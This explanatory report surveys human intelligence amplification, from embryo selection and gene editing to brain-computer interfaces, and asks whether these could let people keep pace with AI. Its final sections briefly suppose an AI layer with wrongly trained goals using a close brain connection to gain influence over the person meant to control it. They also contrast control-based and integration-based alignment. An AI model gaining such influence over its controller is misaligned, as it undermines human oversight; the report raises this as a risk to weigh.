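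A polygenic score adds up these tiny effects. Researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much IQ changes, on average, with each extra copy of a variant. To score a new person, they count the copies that person carries (none, one or two), multiply each count by the estimated effect, and add up the results. Suppose one variant is associated with a gain of 0.03 IQ points per copy and another with a loss of 0.02. Someone with two copies of the first and one of the second gets 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 points from these two variants. The full score can include up to several million variants.

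Embryo selection applies such scores during in vitro fertilization (IVF). The clinic fertilizes several eggs, removes a few cells from each embryo and has a laboratory read their DNA. The parents compare the scores and decide which embryo to implant. They can only pick the best of the embryos they have, because the procedure doesn't alter any DNA.

### The arithmetic of choosing the best embryo

The expected gain, compared with implanting an embryo at random, is

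gain = E(n) × s

Here s is the standard deviation (spread) of predicted IQ among the sibling embryos, and E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution (bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. E(n) is 1.16 for 5 embryos, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, gives an example that assumes perfect prediction and a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on the paper, describes the 7.5-point figure as conservative. Under these assumptions, selecting the best of 10 embryos gains 1.54 standard deviations, or about 11.5 points, and selecting the best of 100 gains 18.8 points. Using ten times as many embryos adds only about 7 points because each additional embryo is less likely to beat the best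 so far.

One way to get 7.5 is to assume that genetic differences account for half of the variance in IQ. Siblings share much of their DNA, so only about half of that genetic variance, or a quarter of the total variance, occurs within families. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it falls to half of the population's 15 points.

Real predictions are imperfect. If r is the strength of the prediction within families, on a scale where 1 would be perfect, then

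s = 15 × r × √½, or about 10.6 × r.

### How well the scores work within families

A genetic score can look more predictive than it is. If well-off families tend to share certain variants for historical reasons, the score will partly measure family wealth, which is the same for two embryos of the same couple. Comparing siblings removes most of this problem, and *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that this check matters especially to companies whose whole business is comparing genomes from one family.

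The geneticist Sasha Gusev calculates in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that choosing the best of 10 embryos would gain about 3.5 IQ points, using a public score that explained 4.9% of the variance in IQ. Even an ideal score of this kind could explain only 14% of the variance, according to an estimate from a large sibling study, and the gain would then be about 6 points. Gusev notes that one person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

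Newer commercial scores do better. One of them, tested on 4,642 pairs of British siblings, had a strength of 0.41 across the population and 0.36 within families. The siblings' ability was measured with a 13-question test that took a few minutes, and a test that noisy makes the relationship between genes and ability look weaker than it is. When the score's makers corrected for this, the within-family figure rose to 0.46. In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics presented another model. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that it explained about 19% of the variation in the company's family-based evaluation. The company advertises a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos, which is the gap between the highest and the lowest. The expected gain over an average embryo is 7.2 points.

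| Predictor | Spread among siblings | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's perfect predictor | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| Public score (4.9% of variance) | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Gusev's ceiling (14% of variance) | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Commercial score, uncorrected | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| Commercial score, corrected | 4.8 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 12.1 |
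| Nucleus, 2026 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 11.7 |

The commercial score conflicts less with Gusev's ceiling than it seems to, because it is just below the ceiling before the correction and exceeds it only afterward. The correction is reasonable in principle, since parents care about a child's ability, not their score on a short quiz. But its size depends on how unreliable the quiz was, so 6 to 7 points is a fair range for the best of ten embryos.

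There are other reasons for caution. The makers of the commercial score have kept its construction secret, so outsiders cannot verify its accuracy, and one reviewer of their paper recommended rejecting it for that reason. The score kept only about two-thirds of its strength in African American children and three-fifths in East Asian American children. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) found a larger drop within families in another group of siblings. Gusev also notes that in British data, genetic effects on a child's own IQ ran largely opposite to the effects associated with the parents' genes. Nobody has convincingly explained this, which suggests that the scores contain something researchers do not yet understand.

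An average gain is also a poor guide to how one child will turn out. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a score as strong as Nucleus claims would correctly predict which of two embryos would have the higher IQ about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All these figures come from models or from data on adults. The first baby from polygenic selection was born in 2020, so nobody has tested the adult IQ of anyone selected this way.

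Most couples have fewer than ten usable embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, puts the typical number at around five, and not all of these will survive freezing, implant and reach birth. Branwen modeled selection in two real groups of IVF patients using the best genetic score of 2016. Choosing among ten embryos with that score would be expected to gain 3 IQ points, but the modeled gains for the two groups were 0.4 and 0.7 points. Today's scores are a little over twice as strong, which would raise those gains to between 1 and 2 points. Younger couples who go through several rounds of IVF could do much better.

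### Why strong amplification needs other methods

With a spread of 4.6 points, gaining 30 points would require choosing the best of about ten billion embryos. Improving the score would help, but even with Shulman and Bostrom's perfect predictor, choosing the best of a thousand embryos gains only 24 points. Strong amplification therefore requires a way to produce or assemble DNA that a couple would almost never pass on by chance.

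TsviBT argues in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that existing scores are good enough for this. If a score explains about a ninth of the variance in IQ, then raising the score by one standard deviation raises IQ by about a third of a standard deviation, because √(1/9) = 1/3. Raising the score by ten standard deviations would therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. The within-family results support this ratio within the normal range. But no living person has a score ten standard deviations above average, and nobody knows whether the small effects keep adding up that far above average.

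**Eggs grown from stem cells.** The supply of eggs limits ordinary embryo selection. Stem cells can multiply in a dish and turn into other kinds of cell, so a laboratory that could turn them into eggs could provide a couple with hundreds of embryos. At Nucleus's claimed accuracy, the best of 500 would gain about 14 points. Japanese researchers have grown eggs from mouse stem cells and bred healthy pups from them, but doing this with human cells is harder. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported a different method. They put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and made the nuclei shed half their chromosomes. After fertilization, about 9% of the 82 resulting eggs grew into embryos around six days old, but these had abnormal chromosomes.

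TsviBT considers the main obstacle to be the epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active. Natural eggs and sperm carry a particular pattern of these marks. A laboratory cell can have the right DNA and still fail to develop into a healthy baby because its marks are wrong. Scientists do not fully understand the correct pattern and cannot reliably produce it.

Shulman described iterated embryo selection in 2009, according to the EA Forum's topic page *iterated embryo selection*. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, grow eggs and sperm from their stem cells, combine them to make new embryos, and choose again. Shulman and Bostrom thought each cycle might take six months or less. If each cycle added 7 IQ points, five to seven cycles would add 30 to 50 points in about three years.

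The method needs control over every step from stem cell to egg and back, and small errors could build up with each cycle. To avoid inbreeding, the laboratory would need many donors or would have to use part of the selection to remove harmful variants, so the resulting children might be only distantly related to the couple who raise them. Branwen estimated the cost at $1 million to $100 million, although a program could spread it over many children.

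**Chromosome selection.** An embryo's good and bad chromosomes mostly cancel out, which is why siblings' scores lie close together. Choosing each chromosome separately avoids this. Everyone has two versions of each chromosome and passes on one, or a mixture of both. If a laboratory could take the better version of every chromosome from both parents, the gain would be about five times the spread among siblings, or some 24 points with today's scores. Branwen estimates about 30. But reading the DNA of a sperm or egg normally destroys it, and nobody can yet assemble a chosen set of chromosomes in a cell that could become a baby. TsviBT hopes that using chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm would avoid the epigenome problem.

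**Editing many genes.** Gene editors such as CRISPR change DNA directly, so they could in principle give a child variants that neither parent has. But each edit would add only a small fraction of an IQ point, so a large gain would take hundreds of them. Editors sometimes cut in the wrong place, and the danger grows with the number of edits. A variant may also predict IQ only because people usually inherit it along with a nearby variant that affects IQ. Editing the first variant alone would not raise IQ, though it can still guide embryo selection because the embryo carries both.

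Bostrom also considered "spell-checking". *SRG 4*, a summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, describes this as removing the many small mutations in every human genome. A laboratory could go further and build whole chromosomes from chemicals. In 2016 Branwen thought a full synthetic genome was more than 15 years away and might cost up to $1 billion.

### Drugs, stimulation and gene editing in adults

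Stimulants have small effects on healthy people's mental performance. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of three drugs and found that methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance on mental tasks by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no reliable benefit. If these gains extended to general intelligence, they would equal about 3 and 2 IQ points, and they would last only until the drug wore off. The drugs may not help at all with harder problems. When Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 adults such drugs in 2023 and asked them to solve complex puzzles, the participants tried harder but made worse choices.

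Branwen once said it would not be surprising if creatine, a cheap supplement, raised IQ by 3 points. Julia Sandkühler and colleagues tested it on 123 people in 2023 and estimated a gain of 1 to 2.5 points, which is too small to distinguish clearly from chance in a trial of that size.

Brain stimulation has a mixed record. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues reviewed studies of weak direct current applied through the scalp and found that a single session had no reliable effect on healthy people. In 2022 Shrey Grover and colleagues applied alternating current to people aged 65 to 88 over four days, and the participants' memory for lists of words was still better a month later. The treatment may help older people with failing memories, but this result does not suggest that stimulation could make an able scientist more insightful. TsviBT similarly thinks magnetic stimulation might remove an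 obstacle to good thinking but would not raise a person's best performance.

Editing the genes of adult brain cells could do more. TsviBT puts an optimistic ceiling at 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. A gene editor would have to reach a large share of the brain's billions of cells without damaging their DNA. Many genes that affect intelligence act while the brain is developing, so changing them later may have little effect. No one has measured a gain in intelligence from this method in a person.

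TsviBT doubts that adult methods would be faster than genetic ones, even though they do not have to wait for anyone to grow up. Genetic differences among billions of living people already provide a natural experiment on what makes someone more intelligent. No such data exist for changes to an adult brain, so researchers would have to try one treatment after another and wait months or years to see whether each had worked. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it makes a person better at philosophy. Few patients need such treatments, whereas the techniques behind genetic enhancement also help infertile couples and parents who want to avoid passing on disease, which brings in money and researchers. He says he would probably join an adult program if someone funded it on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

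This is a good argument against expecting strong adult amplification soon. It is weaker as a reason to ignore the adult route, since a method that took 25 years to invent would still arrive as early as a reproductive method that took five, and it would work on people who already have expertise. (Implants in the brain raise separate problems, which the next section covers.)

### Companies that sell or develop these methods

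Genomic Prediction and Orchid established the market by screening embryos for the risk of common diseases. Heliospect then became the first company to offer selection for enhancement, according to *How to Make Superbabies*, which puts the expected gain from its service at 3 to 7 IQ points. Herasight also predicts intelligence. Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025 for $5,999, a price reported in Scientific American's sharply critical *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. By December 2026, Nucleus offered screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predictions of height, eye color and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

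Other companies are working on the stronger methods. Conception, in California, has been trying to grow human eggs from stem cells. Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, two American start-ups that announced their plans in 2025, want to edit embryos to prevent inherited disease. None of them sells these techniques to parents as a way to raise intelligence.

Professional bodies have objected even to the selection services. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine stated that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening because there was insufficient evidence of its safety and benefit. It also said that choosing embryos for intelligence lies outside reproductive medicine. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, which polices advertising on behalf of American industry, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. It found that the company had not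 shown it could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. Both sides can be right about the numbers, because selecting embryos by a polygenic score can raise average IQ and still often miss the embryo that would have the highest.

Neither body can force a company to stop. Live Science (2026) reports that scientists have not agreed on how accurate a score must be before parents use it, and that companies face few requirements to disclose the studies behind their products.

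### What the law allows

The United States has no federal law against choosing embryos by predicted intelligence. Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for serious medical conditions that its fertility regulator has approved. Germany limits embryo testing to serious hereditary disease and the risk of miscarriage or stillbirth. But the Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British patients were obtaining their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company for ranking.

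Heritable editing, which changes DNA that a child would pass on, faces much stricter rules. Since 2015 the US Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of it. British law forbids clinics to implant an edited embryo. China made implanting one a crime in 2021, after the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in 2018 and went to prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it.

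In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They argued that the technique is unsafe and that families who want to avoid a genetic disease usually have other options, including embryo screening. Their members develop gene therapies for living patients, so they also have reason to fear that a scandal over edited babies would damage the whole field.

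A moratorium on editing until 2035 might not delay strong amplification much. Repeated selection and chromosome selection rearrange DNA that people already carry, so the moratorium might not cover them. However, laws in several countries forbid making a baby from laboratory-grown eggs or sperm, and regulators elsewhere would certainly want to examine the first attempt.

### Objections and replies

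**Trade-offs between traits.** Genes that raise one trait may worsen another. Gusev calculates that choosing among ten embryos for educational success could multiply a child's risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4, for example from 1 in 100 to 1.4 in 100. Many parents might accept that increase if they knew about it. He also cites positive genetic correlations between IQ and both autism and anorexia. Parents could instead use a score that weighs several traits together. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, the psychologist Russell Warne and Jonathan Anomaly discuss why most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, which suggests that many already do something similar.

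The makers of the commercial score looked for side effects in more than 5,000 American children of European ancestry. Children with higher scores tended to have fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, and no more signs of autism than other children. This is reassuring for small gains, although the children were only nine or ten and bipolar disorder usually appears later.

The worry is much harder to answer for gains of 30 to 50 points. TsviBT himself raises it as "Algernon's law": if a simple genetic change made people more intelligent with no drawbacks, natural selection would probably have spread it already. He replies that some of the old drawbacks no longer matter, such as higher energy use by the brain, which was a handicap when food was scarce. Selection also removes slightly harmful mutations only slowly, so many may remain. These replies make large gains plausible, but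 only the first children could show whether someone so far outside the normal range would be healthy.

**Inequality.** D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, warns that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, adds that the companies press parents to help their children compete from the start of life. The advantage is now small compared with what money already buys. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by 1 to 5 points, so a year or two of education may raise IQ as much as selecting the best of ten embryos. Gusev recommends education for this reason.

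Strong amplification could open a gap between people who use it and people who don't. Supporters reply that the cost of reading DNA has fallen enormously and that governments could pay for access. But Branwen doubts that more than about a tenth of Americans would ever go through IVF to select embryos, so the gap could open even if the service were free.

**Eugenics.** In the twentieth century, governments sterilized people they considered unfit. Defenders of enhancement distinguish this from a "liberal" eugenics, in which parents decide for themselves and the state stays neutral. In *A not so new eugenics*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the difference is less clear than they suggest. Some defenders hold that parents have a duty to have the best child they can. If parents all act on that duty with the same idea of the best, the result may be much the same as that of a state program.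 The defenders' distinction works better for selection that parents are free to refuse than for a program that aims to produce thousands of exceptional researchers, because such a program has its own purpose for the children.

TsviBT concedes that a baby cannot consent, unlike an adult who volunteers for treatment. But no child consents to the genes it gets by chance either, and without selection the parents would have had a different child, so the selected child would not have existed. This defense does not cover editing, which might injure an embryo that could have become a child anyway. It also does little to justify using an untested procedure on the first children, whichever method is used. Supporters accept that the early children would bear more risk and propose long testing in animals first.

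Public opinion may change if those first children do well. Surveys have found that only 13% to 28% of people approve of testing embryos for intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that IVF was similarly unpopular until the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

### Lead times

The dates below include one year from treatment to birth, where treatment is already available, and 20 to 25 years for a child to grow up and train as a researcher. For eggs grown from stem cells, the starting point is 2033, the median forecast for the first live birth on the forecasting site Metaculus. The date for repeated selection adds three years of laboratory cycles and assumes nothing goes wrong, so it is close to the earliest possible.

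| Method | Possible gain in IQ points | First birth or use | First trained adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among 5 to 10 embryos | 4 to 7 | Now | 2047–2052 |
| Selection among 500 embryos from stem cells | About 14 | 2033 | 2053–2058 |
| Repeated selection | 30 to 50 | 2036 at the earliest | 2056–2061 at the earliest |
| Chromosome selection | 24 to 30 | No dated forecast | 20 to 25 years after first birth |
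| Editing many genes in embryos | 30 or more in principle | After 2035 if countries adopt the moratorium | After 2055 |
| Drugs and stimulation | 0 to 3 | Now | Immediately |
| Editing adult brain cells | 30 to 45 at most | Probably decades | Soon after treatment |

Money can shorten only part of these waits. If a reproductive method needs ten years in the laboratory and its first children need another twenty to grow up, doubling the pace of research cuts the total only from 30 years to 25.

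## Could brain-computer interfaces let people keep up with AI?

Brain-computer interfaces probably can't let people keep up with AI, although they work in adults and so avoid the twenty-year wait for a child to grow up. The best implants of 2026 let paralyzed people move a cursor about as fast as someone using a mouse and speak about half as fast as a healthy person. Healthy people already exchange information with computers quickly through their eyes, ears and hands, and seem to be limited mainly by how fast they can think.

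### How an interface reads the brain

Neurons signal one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which a nearby electrode can pick up as small changes in voltage. Sensors on the scalp need no surgery, but the skull blurs together the activity of millions of neurons. Electrodes on the brain's surface, or inside one of its blood vessels, get a clearer signal. Electrodes pushed into the brain can detect single neurons, but they damage some tissue.

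Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, puts its electrodes into the brain. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the operation on Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads into the motor cortex, which controls movement. The threads carry 1,024 electrodes, and a device the size of a quarter sends their signals to a computer wirelessly.

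A program called a decoder turns the signals into commands. To train it, the user watches a cursor travel to a known target and tries to move it there. The program learns how each neuron's firing rate relates to the intended movement. In the simplest kind of decoder,

rightward speed = w₁(r₁ − b₁) + w₂(r₂ − b₂) + …

Here r is a neuron's firing rate, b is its resting rate and w is the weight the program has learned for it. Suppose one neuron with a weight of 0.5 fires 30 times a second, up from a resting rate of 20, and another with a weight of −0.2 fires 5 times a second, down from 10. The cursor then moves right at 5 + 1 = 6 centimeters a second. A second set of weights controls vertical movement.

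A speech decoder works in two stages. As the user tries to speak, it estimates many times a second which speech sound they intend, and a language model then picks the most plausible words. If the sounds fit both "ice cream" and "I scream", the model uses the rest of the sentence to choose between them.

### Why writing to the brain is harder

Writing to the brain means passing a current through an electrode to make nearby neurons fire. Deep brain stimulators do this to reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease, and cochlear implants stimulate the hearing nerve to give deaf people a sense of sound. Neuralink's planned Blindsight implant would stimulate the visual cortex of blind people.

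A decoder can learn to read brain signals because the computer knows which target the user was aiming at. Writing an idea into a brain has no such known target, because no one knows what pattern of neural activity would amount to understanding a theorem. The current from an electrode also excites whichever neurons are close to it. *SRG 4* summarizes Bostrom's further point that each brain represents concepts in its own way, so a thought copied from one brain would make no sense in another.

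Skills pose the same difficulty. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026) considers copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to match the recipient's hands, muscle control, past experience and way of correcting errors. Jiang thinks stimulation may speed up practice but doubts that it could replace practice, and leaves open whether an interface could one day write purely factual knowledge to the brain.

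### Human trials in 2026

Neuralink had 21 users in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that people with the paralyzing disease ALS may be eligible. Neuralink's implant remains experimental, while the FDA has cleared a rival device, a thin film of electrodes from Precision Neuroscience, but only for up to 30 days in the brain. China's regulator went further in March 2026, approving an implant from Neuracle for people paralyzed by spinal injuries, who use it to work a glove that opens and closes the hand.

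Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, which combines speed and accuracy. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Three people in a 2017 Stanford study reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that able-bodied mouse users reach 8 to 10 bits per second and that one Neuralink participant passed 10 within a week.

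Speech decoding has improved just as quickly. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford, and Sean Metzger and colleagues in San Francisco, published the first systems to pass 60 words a minute, but both got about one word in four wrong. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported a slower system that made far fewer errors. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a result that was both fast and fairly accurate (凤凰网, *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破*, 2026). The result comes from one participant's first week, and the company has not said what the participant was asked to say.

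| Team | Words per minute | Words wrong | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett, 2023 | 62 | 24% | 125,000 |
| Metzger, 2023 | 78 | 25% | 1,024 |
| Card, 2024 | 32 | 2.5% | 125,000 |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000 |

The hardware is still unreliable. Some of Arbaugh's threads pulled out of his brain in the weeks after surgery, and his cursor slowed down. Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient's brain implant is partially 'retracted'* reports that changes to the software later raised his speed above its original level. Musk said only 10% to 15% of Arbaugh's electrodes were working, compared with 39%, or about 400, in the second patient.

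In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) reviews reported complications, including neurological problems around the time of surgery, wound problems and devices that deteriorate. Tu finds the study groups too small, and the follow-up too patchy, to call any design generally safe. If a complication affects one person in ten, there is still a 4% chance that nobody in a trial of 30 people will have it (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Showing with similar confidence that the risk is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 people, with no cases among them. A paralyzed person may reasonably accept a one-in-ten risk to be able to talk again, but a healthy programmer who wants to work faster probably shouldn't.

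All these devices restore a lost function. No trial has shown that an implanted interface raises a healthy person's cognitive ability, and the trials do not enroll healthy people. The closest evidence comes from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues stimulated the brains of 25 such patients when a decoder predicted they would forget a word, and their recall improved by about 15%. Many people with epilepsy have memory problems, so the stimulation may also have restored a lost function.

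### The case for merging with AI

Musk wants Neuralink to do more than help patients. In Fridman's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, a 2024 podcast interview, he says the company's long-term goal is to improve the "symbiosis" of people and AI by increasing the bandwidth between them, the amount of information they can exchange each second. He says that for an AI system that communicates at terabits per second, talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree". In remarks collected in muskwiki's *human ai symbiosis*, he also argues that much faster human output would help align AI with what people collectively want.

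Musk also worries about power. In an older Axios interview, *Elon Musk*, he compares humanity's possible future to that of the gorillas and chimpanzees that humans pushed into small habitats. He says he wants to democratize intelligence so that nobody monopolizes it.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar argument in 2017. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes his view that people can either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or "figure out what a successful merge looks like". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, which in January 2026 announced about $250 million in funding from OpenAI and other investors. The company hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes implanted in the brain.

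Pugnet (2026), a manifesto in *Phase Lock*, is the fullest recent version of the argument. Pugnet contrasts "alignment-by-control", which restrains an AI system from outside, with "alignment-by-integration", which connects human values and intentions to it directly. Pugnet thinks that control may work for a few years but only integration will last, and that people have a brief period to settle its terms. Interfaces would help by carrying more information between mind and machine, by giving AI developers the brain as a model for an aligned intelligence, and by supplying brain data that AI could use to learn what people want.

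These arguments share the sound premise that people direct AI through keyboards and screens and increasingly struggle to follow what it does. An implant that provided a faster channel would be valuable if people know what they want but can't express it fast enough, but it would change little if they can't work out fast enough what they want or whether the AI system has done it.

### How much bandwidth a person can use

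Bostrom thought that healthy people would gain little from a brain implant, because their senses are already hard to improve on. In *Superintelligence* he noted that the retina sends nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain, which has a lot of tissue specialized for interpreting them. An implant would have to work as well as the eye, and it would add the risks of surgery. Even if it delivered more data, people would not think or learn faster unless the rest of the brain improved as well.

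Measurements of vision support him. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, puts the information leaving the retina at about a million bits per second, a tenth of Bostrom's figure. It adds that only about 10,000 of these bits reach the main input layer of the visual cortex and that 100 or fewer enter awareness. By either retinal figure, the eye delivers thousands of times more information than a person consciously takes in.

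In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology used nearly a century of research on tasks such as typing, memorizing digits and solving Rubik's cubes to estimate how much information people's choices contain. The estimates ranged from about 5 to 20 bits per second, with an average near 10, according to Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*.

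A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each new character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist presses the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that, for the senses, Zheng and Meister multiplied the 6 million cone cells in one eye by about 270 bits per second each, which gives 1.6 billion bits per second.

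If they are right, an implant can't make a healthy person communicate much faster than speech. Meister says Musk could do as well with a telephone. In 2024 Musk guessed that implants might reach a million bits per second within about five years. To get there from today's 10 or so, their speed would have to double roughly every two months until 2029, and the user would have to produce information that quickly too.

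The same measure can be used to compare people with AI. At one bit per character and five characters per word, words per minute divided by 12 gives bits per second. The table uses typical human speeds and assumes a model that writes 100 tokens (word fragments), or about 75 words, a second.

| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary typing | 40 | 3 |
| Neuralink's speech participant | 75 | 6 |
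| Speaking | 150 | 13 |
| Silent reading | 240 | 20 |
| One AI model | 4,500 | 375 |

In an eight-hour day this model would write about 2.2 million words, which would take a person 150 hours to read. An implant that doubled reading speed would cut this to 75 hours, and a company may run thousands of copies of the model at once. People who want to supervise AI therefore need good summaries and reliable checks far more than a faster connection.

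### Objections to the 10-bit limit

The figure depends on how one counts. Matt Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* puts speech at about 40 bits per second, three times the figure in the table. Although Angle runs Paradromics, which makes high-bandwidth implants, he largely accepts that human decisions are slow. He replies that people care about experience as well as decisions. Reading about the Grand Canyon takes few bits, but it is no substitute for seeing it. He also notes that a slow stream of decisions still needs a detailed sensor, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a short license plate. These are good reasons to build better implants for blind and paralyzed people, but they don't suggest that an implant would help healthy people think faster.

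Jiang points out that all the measurements come from people using their bodies, so they can't rule out that the brain forms plans faster than the body can act on them. Nobody has measured this, but Jiang doubts the difference is large, since the brain evolved to control a body and its rhythms have stayed nearly the same across mammals whose brains differ in size by a factor of thousands.

Bit rate is also a poor measure of how much meaning is conveyed. Musk observes that one word can stand for an idea that would otherwise take ten, provided the listener already knows the idea. In the LessWrong post *Most Frontier Employee Work in 2028 Will Be Done Through Brain-Computer Interfaces*, programjames (2026) uses this point to make the best argument for interfaces. An AI researcher may know intuitively what experiment to run but still take hours to describe it in English. If a model could draft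 the description and read the researcher's reaction to each draft directly from the brain, describing the experiment might take minutes, even at 10 bits per second.

This could help experts whose intuitions are good. But people often discover that an idea is confused only when they try to write it down. Musk grants that having to compress a thought may force people to find what is essential in it, and he expects faster communication to be wordier. The staff of AI companies, whose work the post is about, would also benefit first, and this could speed up AI development more than alignment.

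### What would be left for the human part?

An interface might add thinking capacity as well as speed. Bostrom argued that removing every bottleneck would require replacing nearly all the brain's functions with faster artificial ones. The result would be an AI system inside a skull, and anyone who could build it could do so without the surgery. A reader in the discussion of *SRG 4* made the same objection to teams of people and AI, saying that most of the superintelligence would come from the AI. Another replied that the human members would still supply initiative and creativity, without which the AI's abilities would go unused.

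Musk gives the human a smaller role, as a "source of will". In his view, the cortex already does the thinking that serves older parts of the brain, with their drives for food, sex and comfort, and AI would become another layer serving the same drives. This is coherent, but it needs hardly any bandwidth, because a person can approve or reject a plan with a single bit. It is much harder to decide whether to approve a plan that runs to thousands of pages and whose author is much more intelligent than the reader.

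The picture also assumes that the AI layer would serve the person. The cortex and the older parts of the brain evolved together in one body and survive or die together, whereas an AI layer would have whatever goals its training produced. If those goals were wrong, a closer connection would give it more influence over the person meant to control it. Pugnet hopes that brain data would instill the right goals. Such data might show what someone wants in a familiar situation, but an AI system would still have to apply it correctly to situations no human has faced. That is already a large part of the alignment problem, so merging depends on solving alignment and can't replace it.

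Even with a well-behaved AI layer, the user may contribute less of the communication as the device gets faster. A decoder that predicts the rest of a sentence saves the user effort, but the model then supplies some of the words. Jiang argues that a decoded signal becomes something the user has said only once the user has recognized and approved it, so the approval step eventually limits the speed. Removing that step would make the device faster but leave less of the communication to the user.

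### Technology coupling

Bostrom's main example of technology coupling was whole brain emulation, or uploading, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer. Some people would prefer emulations to arrive before other kinds of advanced AI because an emulation of a decent person would presumably have that person's motives. But the research would also reveal how parts of the brain work, and engineers could copy those parts into AI long before anyone could emulate a whole brain. Bostrom called the result neuromorphic AI and thought it might be the most dangerous kind, since its builders could imitate the brain's abilities without understanding them or reproducing human motives.

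Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if AI designed from scratch comes first, 10% if emulations come first and 40% if brain-like AI does. If emulation research leads to emulations with probability p and otherwise to brain-like AI, it lowers the risk only if

10p + 40(1 − p) < 20,

so p must be above two-thirds. Bostrom added that a world with emulations would still have to face the arrival of more advanced AI afterward. If that second step carried a risk of 8%, the total risk on the emulation path would be about 17%, and p would have to be above 88%.

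Today's implants are only weakly linked to AI in this way. They record from about a thousand sites in a brain of about 86 billion neurons, mostly in areas that control movement, so they reveal little about how people reason. Brain research helped inspire artificial neural networks, but recent progress in AI has come mainly from more computing power and data.

But brain recordings could become valuable data, and some supporters of interfaces want this. Pugnet counts it as a benefit for alignment. programjames goes further, suggesting that a laboratory could record a thousand employees for about a year and then simulate them. The post estimates that a brain contains about 10⁸ bits from experience and 10¹² from evolution. At 10 bits per second, the behavior of a thousand people working 2,000 hours each would supply only about 7 × 10¹⁰ bits, less than a tenth of the total. The plan therefore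 works only if brain recordings contain much more information than behavior does, or if existing models already supply most of the rest. But a company could profit without a full simulation. If recordings of expert researchers made AI even slightly better at research, wide use of interfaces would bring AGI closer.

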